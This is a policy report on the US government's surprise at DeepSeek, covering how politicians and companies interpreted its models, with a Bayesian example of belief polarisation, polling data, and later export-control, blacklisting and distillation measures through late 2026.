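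An official choosing signposts in October 2022, when the first chip rule came out, would surely have asked about Chinese chip output, the chips Nvidia could still sell and the size of the American lead. The official might plausibly have asked about efficiency too, since a published estimate already existed. A question about the price of a fixed level of performance is less likely, because ChatGPT had not yet appeared and few officials thought of AI models as something people buy by the token. The method signpost also relies heavily on knowledge of o1 and R1. Dropping the price and method signposts leaves the forecast unchanged on both dates, which is the best evidence that it doesn't depend entirely on hindsight.

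This kind of exercise cannot show how often the signposts would have raised false alarms. The table covers one company that succeeded, and only a search through every Chinese developer of 2024 would show how many gave similar signals and then released nothing remarkable. If there were ten, the signposts would have been much less useful than they look. Dewar and colleagues warn that following a single plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works without a competing plan for comparison. The reconstruction shows that the information for a decent forecast was public, but not that a planner would have made one.

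### Why the government was surprised

Amy Zegart, a specialist in intelligence and technology, said in a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that DeepSeek surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed the company for a couple of years. In her view, Washington had believed that the United States was far ahead in large language models. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, had seen a similar split at a meeting in California, where DeepSeek had surprised the China experts but not the people from AI companies.

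Both were reporting what specialists said after the event, when hindsight can make people think they had expected it. At the time, neither Karpathy nor the LessWrong contributor wrote as if they had expected such results. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an early 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that many leading American AI developers also professed surprise. Specialists probably knew that DeepSeek was good, but fewer expected it to train V3 so cheaply.

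Zegart's stronger evidence is about where DeepSeek's researchers trained. Her research assistant looked up the 223 contributors listed on five DeepSeek papers and found good information on 201. Of these, 98 percent had significant training in China, and more than half had never trained anywhere else. Zegart found this more worrying than anything else in the data. It bears on an assumption that none of the seven signposts covers: that China depends on American universities for its best researchers. According to *Institutional Investor*, DeepSeek had published more than ten papers before January 2025, so an analyst could have run much the same search in 2024. But a set of signposts would have prompted that search only if someone had already identified the assumption.

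The Cipher Brief puts more weight on how intelligence agencies work. They still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats, and analysts face heavy bureaucracy if they want to talk to an American company, because the agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. The article acknowledges that outsiders can't know what the agencies knew. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, so at least some people in the government knew of the company.

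The article's list of missed signs is less persuasive. It mentions flattering profiles in the Chinese press, a new office of 1,950 square metres, and a scheme in Hangzhou that reimbursed AI developers for up to 250 million yuan of computing a year. These facts would have drawn attention to DeepSeek, but also to many other companies with offices and local subsidies. They are poor signposts because they would have looked much the same if DeepSeek had never produced a good model. The article does not mention V2 or the R1 preview, which were far better signposts.

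Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, agree with Zegart that the information was available, in academic papers, patents and commercial activity. They blame the surprise on officials who seldom talked to researchers in universities and industry, and on a failure of imagination. They argue that China watchers assumed progress required better hardware and didn't consider that engineers short of chips might write software to suit the chips they had.

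The point about contact is plausible, and it fits the cost forecast, since a planner who had the published trends but no engineer to consult would have been wrong by a factor of seven. The point about imagination is weaker, because officials could have avoided much of the surprise by reading about V2, and because DeepSeek's largest saving came from a sparse design that helps on any chip, not from software written for restricted ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin also base this part of their account on the January 2025 Brookings article, so it adds no independent support for the view that scarcity produced the breakthrough.

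Ikani's *Beyond the binary* (2025) offers a useful way to sort these explanations, though it does not discuss DeepSeek. She objects to calling a warning simply a success or a failure, and instead asks whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether their warning reached the right people, and whether those people were willing to listen. A government can do well on one of these and badly on another. Zegart's account is mainly about understanding. The Cipher Brief and Langan Riekhof and Lin add poor communication between the government and outside experts. All three accounts give little attention to whether senior officials would have listened.

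Even a warning from well-chosen signposts might not have received much attention. Langan Riekhof and Lin name preoccupation with current events as a general cause of surprise, though they don't apply it to DeepSeek. V3 came out the day after Christmas, in the last month of one administration, and R1 came out on the first day of the next. A memo in late November about a Chinese chatbot that was good at mathematics would have competed for attention with the presidential transition.

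The H800 is the clearest case of a warning that officials understood but did not act on quickly. They did not need contact with Stanford to notice the gap in the first rule. More conversations with researchers would probably have made R1 less of a shock in January 2025, but would not have shortened the ten months officials took to close the gap.

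## How did party, office and commercial interest shape the conclusions?

DeepSeek surprised Washington, but most politicians and executives decided within days what the surprise meant. Nearly all of them concluded that the United States should do something they had already wanted it to do. R1 was weak evidence on most of the policies in dispute, so they had little reason to change position, even though their consistency looks like bias.

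### The first two weeks

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Donald Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", The Hill reported. He added that it could be "very much a positive development", because companies might spend less and get the same result. When a reporter later asked him whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of the chip controls.

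On 28 January, Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, was much less positive than he had been. She said the Biden administration had "sat on their hands" and allowed China to develop the model, but did not say what it should have done instead. She added that the National Security Council was looking into the security risks. Her charge is partly true, since Biden's officials took ten months to close the H800 gap after noticing it. But they had also written the first rules on selling AI chips to China, and had issued their latest a week before R1's release.

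David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI safety. He argued that the order had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own. A bigger problem with the argument is that an American company could have trained V3 without reporting it, because the order's reporting threshold for training runs was 10²⁶ operations and V3 took about a thirtieth of that. Trump had also revoked the order on 20 January, before most of Washington had heard of R1.

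Sacks also said that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models. This fits badly with his first claim, that Biden's order had crippled American AI, because if R1 depended on o1, it depended on a model that OpenAI built and released while the order was in force.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, used almost the same phrase as Trump, but he directed it at Congress rather than industry. In a speech published by Senate Democrats as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he called DeepSeek "a wakeup call that Congress desperately needs". He compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, and warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. He wanted both parties to pass AI laws and spend more money.

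House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, treated DeepSeek as one more example of Chinese misconduct. According to *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, a 30 January report by the law firm Mintz, he called China a "terrible trading partner" that steals intellectual property, and left the response to Trump. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, said companies needed clarity about federal rules as soon as possible, though they had needed it just as much before R1.

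The main bipartisan statement was a letter from the House China committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. They asked the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to review tighter controls on the chips DeepSeek used and on shipments through third countries, according to the consultancy FGS Global. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, went much further with a bill that would have banned trade in AI technology with China, along with joint research and some investment.

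Former Biden officials defended the controls they had helped to write. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March that DeepSeek was talented but still short of computing power, and that Washington should tighten the controls. Saif Khan and Chris McGuire, two of his former colleagues, made the same argument a year later about the Blackwell allegation.

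For all this activity, Mintz saw no sign that Congress would speed up any new AI legislation.

### What the companies said

Nvidia had just suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in history. It called R1 an excellent advance and said that DeepSeek's chips complied with the export rules and that serving such models to users takes large numbers of Nvidia chips. Two weeks earlier it had attacked the diffusion rule as "misguided". If DeepSeek had used only legal chips, there was no need to punish Nvidia, and if reasoning models needed more chips, investors had no reason to sell. Both claims served Nvidia's interests, but later sales supported the second.

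Sam Altman of OpenAI praised R1, especially for its price, and in the same message said that computing power now mattered more than ever. His company was then raising enormous sums to buy it. Two days later OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had copied its models, and said it was working with the government to protect them. A company that sells access to closed models would rather a rival had copied it than matched it independently. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said the day before that DeepSeek had found some of o1's core ideas independently. His remark deserves more weight on that point because it went against his employer's interest.

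Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the chip controls before R1 was released. On 6 January he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Trump in the Wall Street Journal to keep and strengthen them. After R1, Amodei argued for the same policy at greater length in an essay. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may become available to American buyers such as Anthropic. This gives Amodei a motive to support the controls, but whether his cost estimates were right is a separate question. His essay was easier to check than most statements from those weeks.

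DeepSeek's results were most awkward for Meta, because V3 had outperformed its best open-weight model with an eleventh of the chip-hours. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the lesson was that open models were overtaking closed ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. This interpretation supported Meta's strategy of releasing open models, even though DeepSeek had beaten its own. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January that there would be a global open standard and that it ought to be American. He also kept his plan to spend at least $60 billion on infrastructure that year.

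The investor Marc Andreessen had advocated open AI models for years and sat on Meta's board. Meyer reports that Andreessen agreed with Trump that lower costs were good news. The kind of start-ups his firm backs would benefit from cheap, capable models that anyone can download.

### Twelve speakers compared

The table sets what twelve speakers said after R1 beside what they had wanted before it.

| Speaker | Party or employer | Position before R1 | Reading of DeepSeek | Policy urged | Stake |
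|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Republican, president | Dec. 2023: promised to cancel Biden's AI order | AI is getting cheaper, which is good | Companies should compete harder, with fewer rules | Had just announced a $500 billion private data-centre project |
| David Sacks | Republican, White House | Dec. 2024: accepted a post under a president who had promised the repeal | The race is close; DeepSeek learned from OpenAI | Fewer rules for American companies | Defends the president's policy; venture capitalist |
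| Mike Johnson | Republican, Speaker | July 2024: promised a set of bills against China | China steals and is gaining on the US | Left to Trump | Leads Trump's party in the House |
| Chuck Schumer | Democrat, Senate leader | May 2024: proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI research | China is catching up | New laws and investment | Co-wrote the spending plan |
| John Moolenaar | Republican, House China committee | Dec. 2023: committee report urged tighter technology controls | DeepSeek exploits American technology | Tighter chip controls | Heads a committee that exists to counter China |
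| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Democrat, House China committee | Dec. 2023: same report | DeepSeek depends on chips the US could restrict | Tighter chip controls | Senior Democrat on the same committee |
| Josh Hawley | Republican, senator | Sept. 2023: proposed export limits on AI, with a Democrat | American money and technology help China | A ban on AI trade and joint research | Known for hostility to China and to large technology companies |
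| Ben Buchanan | Former Biden adviser | Until Jan. 2025: worked on the controls | Talented but short of chips | Tighter chip controls | His own record |
| Nvidia | Chipmaker | Jan. 2025: attacked the diffusion rule | A legal advance that needs more chips | No new limits | Sales to China and to everyone else |
| OpenAI | Closed models | July 2024: called for an American-led coalition on AI | Impressive, but possibly copied | Protection for American models | Sells what DeepSeek undercut |
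| Anthropic | Closed models | Jan. 2025: urged tighter chip controls | On trend; chips still decide | Tighter chip controls | Competes for customers and chips |
| Meta | Open-weight models | July 2024: called open-source AI "the path forward" | Open models are winning | An American open standard | Its own open models |

This sample is small and not random. It favours people who spoke forcefully and whose earlier views are easy to find, and it leaves out anyone who kept quiet or admitted they were unsure. Buchanan spoke several weeks after the others.

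Party was a poor predictor of the conclusions people drew. Two of the five Republicans and two of the three Democrats or Democratic appointees asked for tighter limits on China. Moolenaar, a Republican, signed the same letter as Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, but disagreed with Sacks, a fellow Republican, about what the government should concentrate on. Mintz described the Republican split at the time. Trump's technology advisers thought regulation hindered innovation, while others in his camp, and sometimes Trump himself, wanted a hard line on China even if it hurt American companies. The Democrats differed less, since Schumer's spending and Krishnamoorthi's controls were compatible.

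Office is a better predictor of the conclusions. The two White House officials in the table emphasised competition and fewer rules, while the two leaders of the China committee emphasised chips. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected something like this. On 28 January he told Meyer he could "guarantee" that national-security officials would respond less positively than technology enthusiasts had. But members seek seats on a China committee partly because they already worry about China, so the office may not have caused the view. With only two people in each group, it is also easy to find a rule that fits.

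All four companies' conclusions were consistent with their commercial interests, but this is weak evidence that those interests shaped them, because a company usually has several interests and an observer can pick the one that matches. OpenAI could have served its interests by dismissing R1 to protect its prices, praising it to justify buying more chips, or calling it a copy to win government protection. It did the last two. Commercial interest was a better guide to what a company would not say. Nobody should have expected Nvidia to ask for tighter controls, or Meta to conclude that publishing model weights had been a mistake.

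The best predictor of the policy a speaker urged after R1 is their earlier position. The two match, at least in general direction, in eleven of the table's twelve rows. Sacks is the exception only because his row gives an appointment rather than an opinion. The pattern is partly a result of selection, since the table favours people with well-known earlier positions. Interest and ideology probably shaped those positions too, so the match may just reflect an interest the speaker already had.

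### People who changed their minds

The clearest change came from Altman. Four days after praising R1, he wrote in a public Q&A on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though not everyone at the company agreed. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. The reversal was real, but it also suited OpenAI commercially, since its customers could now download a competing model for free.

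Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. By December he said that China had caught up remarkably in six months. V3 had not yet come out, so he had changed his view on evidence that was already public. Schmidt invests in AI and defence companies and was hardly neutral, but few others publicly revised their estimates before the news forced them to.

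Mintz reports that some leading AI companies that had argued export controls stifled innovation and trade began supporting tighter controls in late January. It doesn't name the companies, but Anthropic can't be one of them because it already supported the controls.

People with less to defend found it easier to admit confusion. The LessWrong contributor did so after R1's preview, but no politician in the table did.

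### What the framing changed

The politicians described the same event in the same week, using some of the same words, so comparing their statements shows fairly well which parts of the message depended on the speaker.

The speakers differed most over whom to blame. Leavitt blamed Biden, Johnson blamed China, and Schumer blamed nobody but reminded the Senate that he had made AI a priority in the last Congress. They also differed in urgency, from Trump's "very good development" to Schumer's warning about military and economic decline. Each speaker proposed a remedy, nearly always one they already supported.

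None of them questioned that China was a serious rival in AI. Even Trump, who denied that DeepSeek was a threat, told companies to concentrate on "competing to win". This shared view predated DeepSeek and persisted in every interpretation of its releases. It settled little about policy, because someone who held it could want more chip controls, fewer domestic rules or a larger research budget.

The comparison shows only that the speakers framed the event differently. It can't show that any of these framings persuaded a listener.

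### Bias, and how to recognise it

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a conclusion must first build a justification that would seem reasonable to someone neutral, so they search their memory and the evidence until they find one. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It doesn't require dishonesty, and the person doing it usually feels fair-minded.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments with 126 and 136 American students. The students were told to set their feelings aside and rate four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. They still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and they spent longer on opposing arguments, using the time to attack them. In another task, the students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, each labelled with its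 source. The most politically knowledgeable third chose 70 to 75 percent of theirs from groups they already agreed with.

That third also ended up with more extreme views after reading a balanced set of arguments, while students with little knowledge or weak opinions mostly did not. Knowledge seems to have helped students defend what they already believed. If the same holds in Washington, the people who could explain chip-hours would be among the most biased. The finding needs some caution, though, because the participants were students in introductory courses, gun control arouses stronger feelings than interconnect speeds, and Taber and Lodge acknowledge that many earlier attempts to measure such polarisation directly had failed.

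One sign of this bias is uneven scrutiny. In January 2025, many defenders of the controls criticized the $5.6 million figure in detail but repeated an estimate of 50,000 chips that rested on anonymous sources. Many critics of the controls did the reverse.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected dated predictions from 284 specialists over nearly two decades and later went back to many of them to study how they responded when forecasts failed. Those who had been wrong rarely gave up the theory behind the forecast. They said that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, that it had nearly come true, or that it was right but early. Experts whose forecasts had come true raised such qualifications much less often.

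Supporters of the chip controls used all three defences, blaming weak enforcement, slow corrections or too little time. Tetlock's list can't show that these claims are false, but a claim is more credible if someone made it before the failure. Officials had noticed the H800 gap two years before V3, so the defence about slow corrections was not invented in January 2025. The claim that the controls needed more time is harder to credit when it comes from anyone who had promised quick results.

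### How honest people can move apart

Two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree more than before. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who plays better. This can happen when the evidence depends on a second fact besides the one in dispute, and the two people hold different beliefs about it.

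For DeepSeek the second fact could be how many advanced chips the company had. Suppose Ann and Bill disagree about whether tighter controls would slow Chinese AI. They agree on how likely a model like R1 was in each case (the numbers are invented):

| | DeepSeek had many chips | DeepSeek had few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls would slow China | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tighter controls would not | 0.5 | 0.5 |

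If chips matter, DeepSeek's success depends heavily on having them. If they don't, its stock makes no difference. Ann gives a 60 percent chance that tighter controls would work and an 80 percent chance that DeepSeek had many chips. Bill gives 40 percent and 20 percent. For each of them, the probability of R1 if tighter controls would work is

Ann: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Bill: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

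Ann and Bill both give the evidence a probability of 0.5 if tighter controls would not work. Ann's likelihood ratio is 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36, and Bill's is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. Multiplying their starting odds by these ratios moves Ann from 60 percent to 67 percent and Bill from 40 percent to 30 percent. Although neither has made a mistake, the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 37.

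The example also suggests how to tell honest disagreement from bias. If Ann and Bill had known for certain that DeepSeek had many chips, R1 would have moved both towards tighter controls, Ann to 71 percent and Bill to 52. An honest disagreement like theirs should therefore shrink as facts about the chips come out. Someone who dismisses those facts, or immediately finds a new reason for the old view, probably didn't base that view on beliefs about the chips.

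A second test is what a person would have said if DeepSeek had failed. On the same numbers, a flop would have lowered Ann to 49 percent and raised Bill to 48. Before the event Ann put the chance of a model like R1 at about 61 percent, and her two possible conclusions average out to the belief she started with:

0.61 × 67 + 0.39 × 49 ≈ 60

Nobody who follows the rules of probability can expect to become more confident in a view whatever happens. A supporter of controls who took R1 as proof that they were needed should have been ready to say that its failure would have made them less necessary. Likewise, Sacks would have had to treat a DeepSeek failure as a point in favour of Biden's order, and it is hard to imagine either response.

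Jern and colleagues claim only that divergence alone doesn't rule out that people in real disputes reason like Ann and Bill, not that they do. When they tried random probabilities in arrangements where divergence was possible, it occurred in roughly 5 to 12 percent of cases.

The twelve speakers were often reasonable to keep the same policy after R1, since even someone undecided about whether the controls had any effect should have changed their estimate by only a few percentage points. It is harder to defend the many speakers who treated R1 as confirmation of policies on which it had almost no bearing. Sacks did this most clearly with the executive order.

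### What voters thought

Politicians faced little public pressure over DeepSeek. In mid-February 2025, 57 percent of registered voters had never heard of it and only 7 percent called themselves familiar with it, according to the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the polling company Morning Consult ran for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A year later, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that 42 percent of registered voters had heard of the company, about the same share as in 2025. Democrats were 8 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of it, but this doesn't show which lesson either group drew.

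Polls with a party breakdown mostly asked about China and AI in general. Issues & Insights' *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reports a survey of 1,478 adults conducted from 29 to 31 January, just after the market fell. For the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), YouGov questioned 1,000 registered voters in early May. American Compass, a conservative think tank, campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. All figures are percentages except those in the last row, which are the share who called China a rival or adversary minus the share who called it an ally or potential partner.

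| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that China may surpass the US in AI (Jan. 2025) | 58 | 55 | 68 |
| Government should invest more in AI to compete with China (Jan. 2025) | 53 | 49 | 61 |
| Ban all AI chip sales to China (May 2026) | 50 | 55 | 67 |
| China as rival rather than partner, net (May 2026) | 24 | 46 | 62 |

Republican and Democratic voters held fairly similar views in January 2025. Somewhat surprisingly, Republicans were keener than Democrats on government investment, the remedy Schumer was proposing, even though their own president was talking about spending less. Voters' views don't seem to have divided along the same lines as their leaders' explanations, at least in the first week.

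In a May 2026 survey, voters from the two parties were 38 points apart on China itself but only 17 points apart on a chip ban. No earlier survey asked the same questions in the same way, so we can't tell whether the gap had grown, but the figures do show that politicians agreed about China more than voters did. Democrats in the survey were more likely to say that AI is not a race than to call winning it very important.

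Question wording matters a lot on subjects people rarely think about. ARI found 73 percent in favour of restricting chip sales to China and 10 percent against, but its question began by stating that China relies on American-designed chips to build its AI. It also asked whether Biden had done enough about China's "theft of and access to" American technology, which assumed the theft had happened. Forty-eight percent said he had not and 30 percent said he had. Leavitt might have quoted the result, but it is only a total for all voters, so it can't show whether her charge appealed beyond her own party. American Compass gave respondents arguments on both sides, and 58 percent still chose a complete ban. Support for some restriction is probably real, though its size depends on the question.

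RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) helps explain why public concern was widespread despite limited knowledge. In a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, 72 percent rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more worried about China's. RAND infers that the worry comes from views of China in general. If so, DeepSeek gave people a new example of something they already believed, and voters left officials almost free to choose how to respond.

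## What did Washington change, and did the changes follow the evidence?

Between R1's release and late November 2026, American officials restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again, approved exports of a much better chip, prepared to blacklist DeepSeek but held back, told diplomats to warn other governments about the company, and limited the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Relations with Beijing explain most of the changes of direction better than any new fact about DeepSeek. The campaign against distillation is the clearest exception.

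### Bans on the app and the first bills

The quickest measures targeted DeepSeek's chatbot. Texas barred it from state government devices on 31 January 2025, and New York followed in February. In Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood introduced a No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act within three weeks of R1. Many Western and some Asian governments also barred officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy, according to Newsmax's *State Dept Warns of Alleged AI Thefts by DeepSeek, Other China Firms* (2026).

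These measures name DeepSeek but reflect none of the four readings. They would have made just as much sense if R1 had been mediocre, because the worry was that the app sends users' data to China. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored the data there, so the evidence was solid and anyone could check it.

Josh Hawley took the necessity reading well beyond what R1 could support when he proposed banning AI trade and joint research with China, since more than half of the DeepSeek researchers Amy Zegart's assistant traced had never trained outside China.

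### The H20, restricted in April and released in July

In January 2025 the leaders of the House China committee asked for tighter controls on the chips DeepSeek used. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20, until then the best chip it could sell to China, and for any other chip with equally fast memory or links. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and did not mention DeepSeek.

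R1 had nevertheless given officials a good technical reason for the April requirement, which covered memory speed. The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, but its memory was faster. Fast memory helps reasoning models generate long answers, so R1 had made it more valuable.

Three months later the government changed course. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and whose export China had restricted in April.

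Washington learned nothing about DeepSeek in those three months that supported selling it more chips. DeepSeek's May update of R1 was stronger than the original. In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get barred chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) repeats both allegations, which remain unproven. Based only on facts about DeepSeek, the case for requiring a licence was slightly stronger in July than in April.

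### Deny chips, or sell the second-best ones?

David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defend the reversal by arguing that selling advanced chips to China discourages competitors such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts, The Straits Times reported in February 2026. By their reasoning, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips write their software for them, so Huawei loses customers whose money and feedback would improve its own chips, while the United States keeps the best generation of chips for itself. Lutnick said more crudely in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

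Supporters of chip sales to China concluded from DeepSeek that China has excellent engineers and will have strong AI whatever Washington does, which is close to the view that export controls failed. Huang told investors in May 2025 that China already had AI and that the open question was whether it would run on American platforms.

Supporters of denial saw the same company as a developer held back by a lack of chips, as Liang himself had said. After the Blackwell allegation, Saif Khan argued that approving better chips would be "a lifeline" for Chinese companies. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), John Moolenaar said that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

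Much of the disagreement comes down to one sum:

change in China's computing power = power of the chips sold − power of the Chinese chips never made as a result

Selling chips to China reduces its computing power only if each chip sold stops Chinese factories from making more than its equivalent. That is unlikely while those factories can't meet demand, because buyers will take both American and Chinese chips. Selling therefore almost certainly helps Chinese developers in the short run, so the case for it depends on a later gain, such as a weaker Huawei in five years or customers whom Washington can threaten to cut off. That threat works only on customers who have no other supplier. Washington gave them a reason to look for one when it cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, and that summer Beijing urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip.

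The weak point in the case for denial is that nobody knows how fast Huawei would have improved with more competition from Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4 doesn't settle this, because DeepSeek adapted the model for Huawei's chips, as supporters of sales feared, but very probably trained it on Nvidia's Blackwells. Huawei's chips seem to have become good enough for running models sooner than for training them.

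### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In August he had been open to selling a scaled-down Blackwell, but he later decided to keep Nvidia's best chips for American companies. That made the H200 sale the clearest example of the theory that Washington should sell China second-best chips. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, about 6.7 times that of the H20.

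Trump's announcement mentioned Xi Jinping, who he said had responded positively, but not DeepSeek. The latest evidence about DeepSeek mostly weighed against allowing H200 sales to China. A week earlier, in its paper on V3.2, the company had attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to using less training compute than its closed rivals. On the day Trump announced the legal sales, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, in which prosecutors charged people with smuggling H200s. A supporter of the sales could reply that both facts show how badly Chinese buyers want Nvidia's chips, and therefore how dependent on them they could become.

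In late February 2026, the conditions on the approvals were still delaying shipments, so the decision had done little to help China or hurt Huawei.

### The blacklisting that officials held back

The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, which the department will probably refuse. In 2025 an interdepartmental committee approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list. The Straits Times, citing Reuters' sources, reported in June 2026 that Commerce had never published those additions. Several of the sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. By June 2026 the United States had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

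Listing DeepSeek would have been consistent with the necessity reading but might not have achieved much, because the company already had no legal way to import the best chips, and a buyer that uses shell companies can set up new ones. Whether to list it mattered more once the H200 was on offer. In February 2026 the administration was still deciding whether DeepSeek could buy H200s, months after its committee had approved cutting the company off.

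The trade truce that Washington and Beijing reached in October 2025 explains the whole freeze. Even if officials had come to doubt the evidence against DeepSeek, that would not explain why they also held back the other names, which included companies that the committee had chosen for supplying Russian drones recovered in Poland.

On 23 November 2026 Commerce blacklisted seven entities in Southeast Asia, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. They included Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and an Alibaba unit in Singapore, but not DeepSeek.

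### The campaign against distillation

Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported that the White House promised in April 2026 to act against foreign companies that exploit American models, and singled out China. On 24 April, the day DeepSeek previewed V4, the State Department sent a cable telling its posts around the world to raise the issue with other governments. It also sent a separate protest to Beijing. According to The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and was partly meant to prepare for further American action.

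The cable turned the distillation reading into policy, arguing that distilled models look comparable on selected benchmarks without matching the original's full performance. CAISI's results for V4 Pro, published the following month, fit that description, since the model did much worse on unpublished tests. The cable also accused the developers of deliberately removing safety protections. That is harder to accept, because a student model trained on a teacher's programming answers may never learn what the teacher refuses to do.

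The timing suggests that officials were responding to new information. No comparable campaign had followed Sacks's January 2025 accusation. The cable came two months after the detailed reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it named the same three companies as Anthropic. The campaign also came a few weeks before Trump was due to visit Xi in Beijing, so it went against the administration's interest in a quiet trade truce.

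But most of this information came from two companies that wanted the government to act. A warning is also easy to issue, and the cable did not stop DeepSeek from doing anything. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and called distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. That claim goes well beyond the public evidence on V3 and R1.

### The rule on computing power abroad

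The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has the loosest connection to DeepSeek. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the chip controls announced it without naming the company (BIS, 2026). But the weakness it addresses, China's use of chips in other countries, was part of the DeepSeek debate from the start. Brookings cited it nine days after R1's release.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,980 × 8, or 15,840, so the limit is

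12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, by the estimate in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. On 760 H100s, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would take about five months. A company could therefore repeat V3's training abroad without reaching the limit. It could not train V4-Pro in the same way, since Unemployment Labs' estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells is at least six times the limit. The rule follows the version of the necessity reading in which controls should hold back the largest training runs and accept that others will catch up with older models.

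Officials could have acted much earlier. On ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. That was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Later that year, the government made renting computing power easier by announcing that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule.

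Legal doubt reasonably excuses part of the delay. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to change the law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes. If so, the government did not enforce its own rule for three years.

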